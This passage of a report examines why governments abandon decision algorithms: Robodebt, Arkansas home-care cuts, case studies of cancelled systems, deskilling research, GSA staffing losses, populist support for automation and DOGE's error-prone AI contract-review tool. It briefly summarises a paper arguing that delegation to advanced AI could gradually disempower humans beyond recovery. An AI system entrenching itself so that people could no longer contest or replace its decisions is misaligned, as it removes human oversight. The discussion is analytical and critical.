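The Dutch figures understate the delay, because some families had lost money under the all-or-nothing rule well before 2014. Even so, in all three cases the public knew within about three years that something was badly wrong. English pupils got their grades back in four days in 2020. Redress for the welfare errors took years, and much of that extra time came after the harm became known.

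### Why recognition did not bring redress

The many victims were scattered, and each could think her debt notice resulted from her own mistake. This helps explain why the Eindhoven parents struggled for years to get attention. It explains less about Robodebt after January 2017, when newspaper readers could learn that others had received false debts too. By then the victims needed money and lawyers more than they needed to find one another. Gordon Legal, the firm that ran the class action, agreed to charge only if it won, and Murphy doubted that anyone would have brought the case otherwise.

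Stigma made it harder to complain. Robodebt victims told the court of their shame at being branded "welfare cheats", and some had not wanted to ask a former employer for payslips because they would have had to admit claiming benefits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that the agency avoid language that reinforces such shame. Politicians had encouraged the stigma. Morrison had promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat", and the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called anti-welfare rhetoric "easy populism".

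Popular anger at benefit fraud had helped bring about the Dutch system. In 2013 the press reported that gangs had used Bulgarian migrants to claim Dutch benefits, and parliament demanded a tougher approach to fraud. In both countries, the people whom populists claim to defend were taxpayers, and benefit claimants were accused of cheating them. A backlash on behalf of claimants therefore had to overcome earlier public anger at them.

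The reversed burden of proof created false debts and also concealed them. The department's records could list people who had moved house, lost their payslips or cheated under the same description, as debtors who had failed to explain a discrepancy. The more people failed to answer, the more money the scheme appeared to find. The Australian government had counted on saving A$1.7 billion through its package of welfare measures, mostly from Robodebt, so admitting error would also have created a budget shortfall.

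Official denial probably caused most of the delay in Australia between 2017 and 2019. Officials could give way to the few people who appealed, as they did with Masterton, and keep collecting from the many who did not. This tactic works only while each case stays separate, which is why a test case and a class action succeeded where years of individual appeals had failed.

Once the Australian government conceded, it returned most of the money within about six months, because its records showed how much it had taken and from whom. The records did not show who had lost a home, fallen ill or left a marriage under the strain, so claimants again have to supply evidence of those losses, many years later. About 116,000 people registered for the second settlement. The first, which required no registration, reached more than three times as many. One registrant objected that victims had often been too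 poor at the time to seek the medical help that would now prove their injury.

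## What decides whether a government abandons an algorithm?

English pupils overturned an exam formula's grades in four days, while Robodebt ran for almost three years after the press exposed it. Either case could be unusual, but two groups of researchers have collected dozens of others to find out what usually leads an organisation to drop an algorithm.

### Sixty-one cancelled systems

In 2020 Joanna Redden and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab looked for automated decision systems that public authorities had paused or cancelled. They asked experts in several countries for examples and searched news reports and government documents. Their study, which Carnegie UK published in 2022, lists 61 cases from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. The team examined 12 of these closely and interviewed 23 people.

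About half of the cases (32) concerned policing and the law, and 12 concerned welfare. Authorities had already put 31 of the systems into use, and another 12 ended during development or after a trial. The remaining 18 cases were bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition, in places where the police may never have used it.

Most cases had more than one recorded reason, so the counts add up to far more than 61.

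| Reason recorded | Cases |
|---|---|
| The authority doubted that the system worked | 31 |
| Civil-society groups criticised it or protested | 26 |
| Journalists investigated it | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| The authority worried about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| An official review criticised it | 12 |
| Politicians intervened | 8 |
| Problems with purchasing or ownership | 6 |
| Other reasons | 5 |
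| The supplier withdrew it | 3 |

Doubts about an algorithm's effectiveness could come from ordinary practical problems. Officials in Spokane, Washington, spent nearly three years on a tool for deciding whom to release before trial, then gave up because staff kept leaving, the software had glitches and it did not work properly with the state's court data. Police in the German state of Baden-Württemberg tested burglary predictions for four years, had independent researchers evaluate them, and stopped because the results were disappointing. Sweden switched off a system that enforced the rules for unemployment benefits after a 2018 review found that 10 to 15 per cent of its decisions were wrong.

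In nine of the 19 cases counted as legal action, elected city councils had passed bans after years of campaigning. The other ten were legal challenges. Eight succeeded, one was still pending, and in one the authority dropped the system before a judge could review it. This is not evidence that legal challenges usually succeed, because the list contains only systems that authorities paused or cancelled and so leaves out every lawsuit that failed to stop one. The civil-society figure is also hard to interpret, because it counts a critical research paper the same way as a protest outside city hall.

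It can be hard to tell why a government abandoned an algorithm, even when the case is well documented. In April 2020 the Los Angeles police said they would stop using PredPol, software that predicts where crimes will occur. The police chief blamed the pandemic's effect on his budget, while a campaigner credited years of organising against it. Both may be right, since a chief who has to cut spending might well start with the contract that causes the most trouble. Carnegie UK's researchers acknowledge that they often could not establish what had caused a decision.

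### Six phases, and how they went in Arkansas

In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson and colleagues (2024) studied campaigns as well as cancellations. They searched three databases of AI incidents, academic work and the web, consulted experts, and chose 40 cases that covered varied fields and had enough of a public record. In 24 of them, somebody had abandoned the algorithm in at least one place. The set includes private systems, such as a charity's chatbot for people with eating disorders and a Brooklyn landlord's plan for facial recognition at the door.

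They divide the process into six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. A campaign may repeat some phases or skip others. One of their cases, in Arkansas, closely resembles Australia's home-care dispute.

Arkansas pays for aides who help elderly and disabled people wash, dress and eat at home. Nurses used to visit and decide how many hours of help each person needed. In January 2016 the state's Department of Human Services replaced their discretion with an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs. According to the department's *Court Ordered Information*, the federal government had approved the programme on the understanding that the state would use an "objective tool".

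Discovery happens when people learn that an algorithm exists or does harm. In Arkansas, people found out when their hours of care fell. Ethel Jacobs, who was 90 and bedridden and had advanced dementia, went from 46 hours a week to 35. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016) reports that 47 per cent of participants lost hours.

During diagnosis, critics gather evidence about how the system behaves and who designed it. Johnson and colleagues describe a recipient who asked why her hours had been reduced and found nobody who could tell her. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who led Legal Aid's case against the department, said its leaders did not understand the system well enough to explain it. Litigation allowed his side to question witnesses under oath, which cost about $8,000 in the federal case alone, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Attorney fees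 awarded in Medicaid-hours suit*.

Critics then try to reach a wider audience (dissemination) and to get an answer from whoever controls the algorithm (dialogue). The Arkansas campaign attracted press coverage but very little dialogue. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Seven individuals with disabilities continue the legal fight* (2017) says that its lawyers offered three times in writing to meet officials before going to state court, and that the officials refused.

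The decision therefore came from judges, and it took several attempts. In November 2016 a federal judge ruled that the department had not given adequate notice of the change. Seven recipients then sued in state court over how the department had adopted RUGs. They said their hours had fallen by 43 per cent on average, and the state's supreme court upheld a temporary order in their favour, as Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) records. On 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using the algorithm until the department had properly adopted a rule for it.

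The department responded the same week with an emergency rule that would have let it continue without public notice. Griffen suspended the rule and held the department in contempt of court (Associated Press, 2018). The state's supreme court later overturned the contempt order. Chief Justice Dan Kemp dissented, writing that the department seemed to have got around Griffen's first order "by running to the legislature" (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, *Justices overturn contempt of court order*).

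The stage after a decision to abandon an algorithm is called "death". Arkansas made that decision about three years after RUGs began, and officials scrambled to find another way of allocating care. In 2023 the department agreed to pay $460,000 to settle a lawsuit by three disabled people over cuts to their services. Johnson and colleagues link this payment to RUGs and point out that hundreds of others whose care had also been cut got nothing. Most of the organisations they studied likewise did not revisit an abandoned algorithm's past decisions, though the A-level regrading was an exception.

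Griffen's ruling was about public notice and did not establish that Jacobs needed 46 hours or that the formula was inaccurate. The plaintiffs won the right to a proper public process, but the department could then lawfully have brought back the same formula after publishing its plan and hearing objections. Legal Aid suggested returning to the nurses' judgement, but an official told the state's Medicaid director that this was not an option, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*.

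### What makes abandonment easier

By comparing quick cases with slow ones, Johnson and colleagues identified seven factors that seemed to matter.

| Factor | What they observed |
|---|---|
| Who deals with the algorithm | Companies dropped consumer products sooner than authorities dropped systems used on people who might not know about them |
| Why its owner wants it | Critics could sometimes campaign successfully against an openly stated aim, such as wider surveillance |
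| How much depends on it | A stand-alone chatbot is easier to drop than a formula built into the allocation of care |
| Public notice | Early notice sometimes led to abandonment before anyone was harmed |
| Access for outsiders | Independent tests were very effective, but critics often could not run them |
| Visible criticism | Owners responded sooner when complaints spread online or reached the press |
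| Law and oversight | An explicit ban took less time than a lawsuit under existing law |

Nobody has measured how much each factor contributes, and several usually occur together. But the first and third suggest that governments will be slower than companies to abandon an algorithm. A user who dislikes a chatbot can close it, but someone in Arkansas who needs help getting out of bed can't switch to another Department of Human Services, and the department can't stop allocating hours of care while it decides what to do. Grouping public and private systems together therefore probably makes public ones look easier to abandon than they are.

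Early notice can make a difference. Missouri made its plans for a home-care algorithm public before using it, which let legal aid groups, researchers and home-care nurses estimate its effect on 1,200 patients. In Arkansas, patients learned what the algorithm would do only when it cut their hours.

### Why 24 out of 40 is not a success rate

The 60 per cent figure from Johnson and colleagues probably overstates how often campaigns against algorithms succeed. They needed cases with a good public record, and an algorithm abandoned after a lawsuit leaves a much better record than one that survives a few angry letters. They also counted an algorithm as abandoned if one user had dropped it, even if dozens of others had not.

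Suppose a government runs 1,000 algorithms, people campaign against 50 of them, and it abandons 10 of those 50. If 90 per cent of the successful campaigns are well documented but only 15 per cent of the 40 failures are, researchers will find 9 successes and 6 failures, a success rate of 60 per cent. In fact, the government abandoned 20 per cent of the contested algorithms and 1 per cent of all its algorithms. These numbers are invented, but a collection of documented cases could be this misleading even if nobody made a mistake.

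Public records also miss algorithms that organisations drop quietly. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) compares two kinds of evidence on abandonment. It first searches a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies, finding 91 abandonments by governments and companies. Ethical concerns such as discrimination or surveillance contributed to 81 of these, and feedback from the public, experts or other outsiders contributed to about half.

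They then surveyed people who build or manage AI. The 28 eligible respondents described 17 systems that their organisations had abandoned or, in the respondents' view, should have abandoned. Difficulties in development, such as poor data or weak performance, were a factor in 14 of these, and ethical concerns in only 3. The survey was small and relied on volunteers, but the contrast is consistent with newspapers reporting scandals rather than dull failures. Collections of cases built from public sources therefore probably overstate how often outside criticism leads organisations to abandon an algorithm.

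### When the algorithm comes back

An authority can also abandon a product without giving up what the product did. Spokane replaced its failed tool with another risk assessment, the Public Safety Assessment, which needed less data. Toronto's police chief ordered officers to stop using facial recognition from the company Clearview AI in 2020, but the force had also bought a facial recognition system from another supplier, NEC. Malta halted a video surveillance programme and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. Chappidi and Singh left many cases out of their final count because the system had returned or had never really gone away.

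PredPol survived after some cities dropped it. Public records showed that the company still had contracts with dozens of others. After the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, the company renamed itself Geolitica and changed its slogan from "The Predictive Policing Company" to "Data-Driven Community Policing". In 2023 SoundThinking, which makes a gunshot detection system, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property, and SoundThinking still maintains versions of the algorithms, according to Johnson and colleagues.

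After RUGs had gone, De Liban criticised the state in another lawsuit, over disrupted home care, for relying on algorithms to decide who was eligible for help at all (KHOZ's *Lawsuit for in home care in Arkansas including Yellville woman continues*).

Replacing an algorithm with another can still be an improvement, since the new system may be more accurate or easier to challenge. But a campaign that wants people to make the decisions needs a rule that covers the task as well as the product. A ban on police facial recognition, for example, still applies if the supplier changes its name. Michigan's legislature passed a similar rule in 2017, after the MiDAS scandal, requiring staff to assess unemployment fraud manually.

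An abandoned algorithm may still have effects even if nothing replaces it. In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) argues that old risk scores can stay in people's files and that officials can keep using the algorithm's categories out of habit. This is plausible, but he supports it mainly with general reasoning and two illustrative cases. One is Amazon's discarded hiring tool, where he concedes that nobody has documented any lasting influence on recruiters.

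### Crowds, courts, reporters and agencies

Only a few of the 40 campaigns that Johnson and colleagues studied involved public demonstrations, including those by English pupils and by tenants on a Brooklyn pavement. Each of these campaigns concerned a system meant for a particular place, where the people affected could easily meet.

Organisations abandoned most of the 24 algorithms by choice, without a court order or a new law. Few explained why, so some of those choices may have been responses to public anger. News coverage could prompt such a choice quickly. Oregon had spent four years testing a tool to predict child maltreatment, and decided to stop two weeks after a news investigation, which had also prompted questions from a US senator. New Jersey's attorney general suspended police use of Clearview AI after reading about it in *The New York Times*, having never heard of the company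 before that week.

Courts could overrule an agency that ignored objections, but lawsuits took years and required lawyers who could commit the time. A case against Idaho's home-care algorithm took 2,000 hours of lawyers' work and more than $40,000 in expert fees. Recipients in Arkansas similarly depended on a legal charity.

The nine city bans are the best evidence that ordinary democratic politics can stop an algorithm. Residents and civil-liberties groups persuaded councillors, who could ban the technology without waiting for each victim to prove harm. But the campaigns took years, and they were mostly about police surveillance, which residents could oppose together before it had singled out any of them.

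On this evidence, mass politics alone has stopped few government algorithms. More often, a few lawyers, campaigners or journalists found out what a system was doing and took their findings to someone who could end it. Wider public anger probably made some of those people act sooner, but none of these collections can show how often.

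## Can a government take work back after losing the staff who did it?

Arkansas gave up its home-care formula after about three years, when some nurses presumably still remembered setting the hours themselves. A ministry that drops a formula after fifteen years may find no staff who remember doing the work.

To switch a system off, a government needs an order, someone able to carry it out and perhaps a payment to end a contract, but to do the system's work it needs people who can assess each applicant and defend the decision on appeal. The environmental commission in Texas could close its online portal quickly because it still had staff to read paper forms.

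### How competence disappears

Experienced staff retire, take redundancy or find better jobs, and much of what they know was never written down. The US Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal civilian workforce, lost 35 per cent of its own staff between December 2024 and March 2026. MeriTalk reports that 57 per cent of those who left had served 11 years or more.

Recruits may never learn the work. New caseworkers traditionally start on easy cases, but those are also the easiest to automate, so beginners lose the cases they would have learned from. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, defines deskilling as the loss of a skill through disuse, and describes it as relatively easy to detect because earlier assessments show what the person could do. Someone who never acquired the skill has no earlier results to compare, so a ministry could fill every post without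 noticing that nobody in the office could decide a case unaided.

The records change too. Australian home-care assessors no longer record the funding level they would choose, so an official who took over the decision would have plenty of scores but no recent human judgements as a guide.

Sometimes a supplier owns the system and is the only one who understands it. Horizon, the accounting software Fujitsu supplied to Britain's Post Office, showed false shortfalls in branch accounts, and courts convicted hundreds of branch managers because of them. After a television drama made this a national scandal in January 2024, parliament overturned the convictions within five months. But in 2025 the Post Office was still extending Fujitsu's contract, because it had no other system to run its branches.

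Finally, the workload can grow beyond what people can handle. Robodebt raised the number of cases from about 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week, so checking each one by hand would have taken roughly 52 times as much work. But the government did not have to check so many, and returning a task to people may mean doing less of it.

### An office of 1,000 caseworkers

Imagine an office that employs 1,000 experienced caseworkers when it automates. It stops hiring, and each year it loses 20 per cent of those who remain. After t years it has

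1,000 × 0.8^t

experienced caseworkers left. A replacement needs two years of training. All the figures in this example are illustrative.

| Years after automation | Experienced staff left | Posts to refill | Recruits per experienced caseworker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 200 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 512 | 488 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 262 | 738 | 2.8 |

Suppose the government abandons the software and persuades everyone who is left to stay. If each experienced caseworker can supervise two recruits at a time, then after one or three years of automation the office can refill all its posts in two years. After six years of automation, its 262 remaining caseworkers can train only 524 people at once. The office would have 786 trained staff two years later and would take four years to get back to 1,000. Refilling the posts takes four years instead of two once fewer than a third of the original staff remain, which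 happens in the fifth year of automation.

Training also takes the caseworkers away from cases. If supervising two recruits takes half of a caseworker's time, the 262 can do only as much casework as 131 full-time caseworkers, in an office that needs 1,000.

A larger workload need not lengthen the delay much. If applications doubled during automation, the office would need 2,000 caseworkers. It would still have 786 after two years, and if all of them could then supervise recruits, it could reach 2,000 in another two years. In practice, newly trained caseworkers would be poor teachers, and the government would have to pay twice as much in salaries.

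### Do people lose skills when AI helps them?

The example assumes that the people who stay keep their skills. In medicine, researchers have tested whether doctors do, with conflicting results.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a system, comparing colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures before (28.4 per cent) and 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent), a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

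This before-and-after comparison is too weak to prove the claim in *Brainrot* (2026) that AI "substantially reduced" doctors' ability to do their work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published objections: the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, and detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly.

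A Norwegian trial went further by having each of 13 doctors work without AI, then with it, then without it again. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on their 5,013 colonoscopies and counts those in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth, not always an adenoma) of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
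|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start. In Poland, doctors were still using AI in some procedures when researchers measured their performance in others. Pedersen and colleagues suggest this may explain the different result there, because people may look less carefully while they are used to having help and recover once it is gone.

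That would be encouraging for a ministry that kept its staff, but 13 doctors is a small sample, and three of the inexperienced ones did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The results for the experienced doctors are still statistically consistent with a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one.

Neither study had a comparison group that never used AI, which matters because doctors improve or decline over time anyway. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) offers a stricter definition of what to measure:

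skilling effect = unaided performance after a period of AI help − unaided performance if there had never been any.

A negative result means deskilling. The second quantity can't be observed in someone who has used AI, so a researcher has to estimate it from a similar group that hasn't. The paper calls the existing evidence "nascent".

Experiments tend to find that beginners learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles and could ask an AI for help. Those who asked did worse after the help ended, although weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. The amount of reasoning people did themselves predicted their progress better than how often they asked. *Brainrot* describes a study by Shen and Tamkin of 52 novice software engineers, which found that those with AI understood code less well and were worse at finding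 faults in it, especially if they used the AI passively.

Aviation offers a closer parallel to casework. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still handle the controls fairly well but had more trouble with the thinking that the automation normally did for them, such as tracking their position without a map display. A caseworker's job is almost entirely this kind of mental work.

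None of these studies followed public officials, and most covered months rather than decades. They give some reason to expect that caseworkers who only approve a program's results will lose skill, but much less reason to think they could not regain it with practice. Recovery would be harder for a ministry that has lost its caseworkers altogether.

### An agency that cut first and hired later

The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages buildings and purchasing for the US government, lost 42 per cent of its workforce in the 2025 financial year. The cuts came from the Trump administration's desire for a smaller government, not from automation, but the agency then turned to AI partly to cope with the shortage. In February 2026 one of its technology officials said that AI "could help offset workforce reductions", according to MeriTalk's *FDA, GSA Spotlight How AI is Reshaping Modernization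 Efforts*.

The buildings division of the General Services Administration (GSA) shrank from almost 5,700 people in September 2024 to just over 3,100 in November 2025. *Federal Real Property* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that managers had cut staff first and looked for skills gaps afterwards. In December 2025 they still did not know how many more people they needed. Officials at one agency that rents space from GSA no longer knew whom to contact, and another agency had to extend its project timelines because fewer people were left to estimate costs (Government Executive's *Severe staffing cuts at GSA are harming agencies across government, watchdog says* (2026)).

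GSA began reversing its layoffs within months, withdrawing 392 notices in September 2025. Observador's *Administração de Trump volta a contratar centenas de funcionários despedidos* (2025), which relays an Associated Press story, reports that the staff had been on paid leave for seven months and could return to work on 6 October. They were easy to recall because they had never left the payroll. One former colleague who had found another job later said he would never return to federal employment under the Trump administration.

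In April 2026 the buildings division announced plans to hire 400 people over six months, and in August it advertised 142 vacancies in a single notice, according to Government Executive's *GSA looks to ‘meaningfully increase’ hiring to replenish its workforce* (2026). By November the agency's purchasing arm wanted 1,000 new employees, mostly at entry level (Robles, 2026, *GSA procurement shop aims to hire 1,000 employees with an entry-level emphasis*). Entry-level recruits can fill posts quickly, but they need experienced colleagues to learn from. One anonymous employee told Government Executive that the loss of expertise would "take a decade to recover from". This is one person's guess, but that person has to work with the consequences.

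Meanwhile, GSA has been automating work. Its deputy head, Michael Lynch, set a target of saving a million hours of work and said the aim was to free people for more valuable tasks, not to replace them (Washington Technology's *GSA No. 2 talks ‘million hours challenge,’ scaling agency AI efforts* (2026)). He later put the savings at about 900,000 hours. FedManager's *GSA Reports Massive Jump in AI Use* attributes 400,000 of these to automation and most of the rest to processes that employees had identified for improvement.

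Even meeting the target of a million hours a year would replace only a small part of the staff GSA lost. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so a million hours equals roughly 500 jobs. GSA had about 12,000 employees when the cuts began and lost 42 per cent of them, or about 5,000.

GSA's *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan* says that 49 per cent of the agency's internal processes were "automated effectively" in 2025, and sets targets of 60 per cent for 2026 and 70 per cent for 2027. These percentages count processes rather than hours, and include only automation that scores well on GSA's own scale, so they do not mean that software does half of the agency's work. The plan also repeats a warning from the agency's inspector general about lost institutional knowledge and critical skills.

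Lynch maintains that the smaller workforce has not slowed operations. The plan gives some reason to doubt this, since tenant satisfaction with building management fell from 69.9 per cent in 2024 to 66.4 per cent in 2025. But satisfaction had already fallen slightly the year before, so the cuts may not explain all of the decline.

Some of the people who might maintain or replace the software are leaving too. In September 2026, while other parts of GSA were hiring, the acting head of its technology arm told several employees that they might be reassigned and could resign or retire early instead (FedScoop, *Some GSA tech workers may be reassigned, given option to leave agency*). After broad cuts at the Treasury, one of its units was recruiting technology staff again in November while expanding its use of AI (Bracken 2026, *After broad workforce cuts, Treasury unit looks to add new IT talent*).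 GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) reports that nearly 378,000 people left the federal workforce in 2025 and about 127,000 joined.

GSA rehired staff mainly because it was short of people, and public revolt had little to do with it. The agency had lost nearly half its workforce but still had, in one employee's words, "100% of the work." No machine had taken that work over, so managers could not ignore the shortage. If software had been doing the job tolerably well, they would have had much less reason to hire anyone.

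### Taking work back from companies, and in emergencies

Governments have more experience of taking work back from contractors. In 2014 the British government split up the probation service in England and Wales, which supervises offenders in the community, and private companies took over the supervision of low- and medium-risk offenders. Inspectors severely criticised the results. By June 2021 the public service was supervising all offenders again.

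This was feasible largely because about 7,000 of the companies' employees moved into the public service along with their cases. Even so, the service was short of probation officers for years afterwards, partly because a recruit takes at least 15 months to qualify. A ministry that takes work back from software has no such employees to bring over, because the supplier's engineers have never done work such as assessing an elderly woman's need for care.

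A state can build capacity quickly in an emergency. The British codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park grew from about 200 people in 1939 to around 9,000 by early 1945. In March 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy, Britain's welfare department received nearly a million claims for its main benefit in two weeks. It moved about 10,000 staff from other duties to process them, and most people got paid on time.

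The welfare department managed this partly by suspending some of its usual checks, and overpayments rose from 9.4 to 14.5 per cent of spending on the benefit. It also had thousands of officials who already knew the benefits system. Bletchley Park could recruit mathematicians and linguists from universities, and the public accepted almost any expense. Anger about an algorithm that sets home-care hours is unlikely to persuade a government to spend that much or excuse that many errors.

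### Can a revolt make the problem worse?

Voters who revolt against an algorithm need competent officials to replace it, but the politicians they elect may drive those officials out. In *A Costly Commitment*, Bellodi, Morelli and Vannoni (2024) examined how the administration of Italian towns changed after they elected populist mayors.

The study used data on more than 8,000 municipalities over more than 20 years and concentrated on close elections. A town where the populist narrowly won probably resembles one where the populist narrowly lost, so later differences between them were probably caused by the election result. Comparing all populist towns with all others would be misleading, because badly run towns might be more likely to elect populists.

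Senior officials left more often under populist mayors, and the increase came from forced departures rather than voluntary ones. The share of highly educated officials fell, the towns repaid less of their debt, and more of their contracts ran over budget.

Bellodi and colleagues explain this by the kind of promise populists make. Voters who distrust politicians prefer a simple, unconditional commitment because they can easily see whether the mayor has kept it. An expert official who says that the town can't afford it, or that it will take three years, makes that commitment harder to keep. "We will scrap the algorithm by Christmas" is such a promise, and the officials who object to it may be the ones who know how many caseworkers the office would need.

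The study is good evidence that voters' anger at a government can leave it less able to do what they want. But the Italian elections it examined were not about automation, and its results strictly apply only to close contests. It also does not show that every populist revolt weakens the administration. A movement that wanted people rather than AI to decide benefit claims might well hire them, although other movements would rather have fewer officials altogether.

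### Is delegation irreversible?

Sahoo (2026) argues in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* that lost capacity can make recovery practically impossible. The paper considers a future in which AI far more capable than today's systems allocates public resources. Institutions keep spending on visible crises, their experts leave, and they delegate more to AI, which leads more experts to leave. Once human expertise falls below some threshold, rebuilding it would take years of funding that would always achieve more if spent on the AI, so a rational institution would never pay for it. People could still vote, but nobody would be left who could contest or replace the AI's decisions.

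In simulations using his own model, human capacity reaches this threshold after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 with safeguards such as procedures for contesting decisions. He did not test the model against the history of any real institution, so these figures illustrate his argument and are not forecasts.

One weakness of the argument is that lost expertise can be regained. In the example of the 1,000 caseworkers, 262 people could rebuild the whole office in four years because each trained group helped to train the next. Even an office with no caseworkers left could ask retired ones for help, borrow staff from another region or learn from a country that still did the job by hand. Those options are likely to exist for a long time for benefit claims and home care.

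AI might also speed up the training. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents, many of whom had an AI system that suggested replies. When the system went down, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before they got it. They had apparently learned from its suggestions, which drew on the habits of the best agents. This seems to conflict with the experiments on beginners, unless the effect depends on how people use the AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) takes that view and argues for AI assistants that help users judge whether they are getting enough practice themselves. For example, a ministry could have its old system generate practice cases for recruits to decide before seeing its answers, though somebody would still have to know when those answers were wrong.

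A government might also replace the old task with a simpler one. It could give every applicant with a doctor's letter six hours of home care a week for a year while it trained assessors, or publish a short points formula that a clerk could apply. Some people would get too much help and others too little. That may be acceptable for home care, but would be much less so for tax collection or air traffic control, where a crude substitute could cost billions or kill people.

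Losing the staff who did the work makes delegation slow and expensive to reverse, but nothing in the record of existing systems shows that it makes reversal impossible. Sahoo's argument would be stronger if AI did the work much better than any person could, because voters would then have to accept years of worse decisions to have people make them.

Even now, the time needed to recover is a political problem. After six years of automation, the hypothetical office needs four years to recover, which is longer than an Australian parliament lasts. Unless its predecessors had kept some staff in practice, a government that won an election by promising to stop using the algorithm could face voters again with hundreds of posts still empty and the 82-year-old woman still waiting for an assessment.

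## Why do some anti-elite movements want AI to replace officials?

A politician who drives out officials still needs someone or something to do their work. AI seems able to do it without the government hiring more of the people the politician's supporters resent. Popular anger at elites can therefore increase automation in government as well as reduce it.

### The complaint about officials

If officials take bribes, favour their relatives, support the other party or avoid work, every decision left to their judgement is a chance for abuse. Software has no relatives to favour and draws no salary. It also does what the elected leader's team set it up to do, whereas an official can delay, object or leak. To voters who think officials have been ignoring how they voted, this can look like democracy finally working.

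The complaint about officials is often justified. Officials did most of the damage in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, for example, and someone who has dealt with officials like that could reasonably prefer a machine.

But neutrality and obedience conflict. A system that follows a leader's instructions is only as neutral as those instructions, and a leader could order it to cut funding to opponents' towns. Software also isn't always cheap. Australia's Robodebt scheme saved officials a great deal of work, but the government later agreed to pay A$587 million in settlements on top of the refunds.

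### Two ways to distrust politics

Technocrats defend expert judgement. They argue that a central bank should be independent because setting interest rates takes training and politicians facing an election would do it badly. People who want AI to replace bureaucrats see judgement as the problem, because it can hide bias and corruption. Part of the appeal of software for them is that it won't refuse orders, whereas a central banker is supposed to be able to refuse a president.

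The political scientist Daniele Caramani argued in 2017 that populists and technocrats both dislike parties that bargain between competing interests. Both also assume that there is one correct answer for society, though populists look for it in the people's will and technocrats in expert reasoning. AI can appear to offer both if a leader expresses the people's will and a model supplies the reasoning.

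Italy's Five Star Movement combined populism and technocracy without AI. It attacked the political class and let members vote online through a platform called Rousseau. In 2018, it chose a law professor with no political career as prime minister.

A government that replaces expert officials with AI still needs someone to write the AI's instructions. That person makes many of the choices the officials used to make, often with less training and less public scrutiny.

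### DOGE and the "munchable" contracts

Donald Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) on the first day of his second term, in January 2025, after campaigning against a "deep state" of disloyal officials. DOGE was a small team within the executive branch, not a cabinet department. Elon Musk directed it in practice until he left that May.

One of its targets was contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to former soldiers. ProPublica reported that Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government, quickly built an AI tool that labelled contracts it judged inessential as "munchable". The tool first extracted basic facts about a contract, such as its value, and then assessed whether the VA could do without it. At both stages, the model received only the first 10,000 characters of the contract, or a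 few pages. ProPublica also found that the model's instructions used terms such as "core medical/benefits" without defining them.

Suppose a hospital has a 40-page contract for repairing its scanners, and the first ten pages are standard clauses. The model would have to decide whether the hospital needed the service before reading the description of it.

The tool valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool To ‘Munch’ Veterans Affairs Contracts* attributes some of the errors to the older OpenAI models the VA had available. Lavingia said VA staff later corrected the errors. He also told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says."

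The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. The VA had cancelled about 600 by the time GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, described the investigation, and had not disclosed that AI helped choose them. One of the flagged contracts it cancelled was for maintaining a gene-sequencing device. ProPublica reports that when two senators asked which other contracts had been cancelled, they received a list they called "riddled with errors and inaccuracies".

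DOGE was already choosing contracts to cancel before Lavingia joined, so these figures do not show that the AI caused 600 cancellations. DOGE sometimes gave VA staff only a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited each defense to 255 characters, or about 40 words. People working under those conditions may not have judged the contracts much better than the AI did.

### An AI tool for deleting regulations

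DOGE used an AI tool called SweetREX to review regulations at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). According to a presentation described by FedScoop, the tool would analyse every HUD regulation and recommend "keep, delete, or partial delete". Lawyers would then review the recommendations, and HUD staff would make the final decisions.

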